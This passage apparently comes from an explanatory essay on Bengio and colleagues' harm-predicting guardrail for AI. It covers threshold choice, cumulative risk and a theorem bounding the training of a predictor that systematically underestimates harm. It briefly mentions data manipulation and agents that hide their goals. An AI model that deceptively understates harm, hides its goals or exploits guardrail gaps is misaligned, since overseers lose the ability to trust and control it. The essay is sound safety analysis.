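where the designer chooses the threshold α. Raising the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.02% increases the log-odds by 0.69, while raising it from 50% to 60% increases them by only 0.41. With α = 0.5, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the second, even though the second adds a thousand times as much probability of harm. The designer must therefore consider the starting risk when choosing α.

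A threshold for single actions can also fail to limit the total risk from repeating them. Suppose each blood draw raises the log-odds of serious injury by 0.1, and the guardrail compares each draw only with skipping that draw. With α = 0.5, the guardrail allows every draw, even though a hundred draws would raise an initial risk of 0.01% to about 69%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the risk from the whole series of predictions, but they assume that the guardrail would satisfy this limit if the predictor's probabilities were ideal. A designer would have to make sure this assumption holds, for example by defining the harmful event in terms of the patient's total exposure.

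Their main theorem concerns predictors that would cause harm by systematically underestimating it. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. Training can multiply that share by at most *C*. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor would need many coordinated errors that training wouldn't reward. They don't measure either number in a working system.

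The argument also requires that the predictor interpret questions as people intend them, and that nobody has deliberately manipulated the data or starting assumptions. The program that labels claims is not yet complete. The paper specifies what it must do but not how to build it.

Bengio and colleagues raise and answer several objections to their own proposal. One is that a prediction can change what it predicts, as when a warning about a painful test leads a nurse to take more care. They suggest that the surrounding program choose, where possible, a prediction that stays correct after people react to it. Another objection is that a predictor might contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. They suggest having it output its reasoning as separate claims and checking that the claims' probabilities are consistent, but they acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem.

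Missing data are a more serious problem when the harm is unknown. The theorem excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data, and it doesn't settle whether the data are good enough to reveal a hazard. If no record describes what happens after fifty draws, the predictor should report uncertainty, and a cautious threshold may then block a useful test. If misleading data make the fifty draws look safe, the guardrail may allow all of them. The comparison with doing nothing also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which may be wrong for a patient who needs a diagnosis.

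The 2025 proposal suggests that such a system's predictions could help design experiments. If the program using the predictor ranks experiments by how much they would reveal about harm, it has the same incentive as the robot with the pain readings, even if the predictor has no goals. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls for more research on whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially with an agent that hides its goals. The designer would still have to decide how much harm an experiment may cause and include that harm when ranking experiments.
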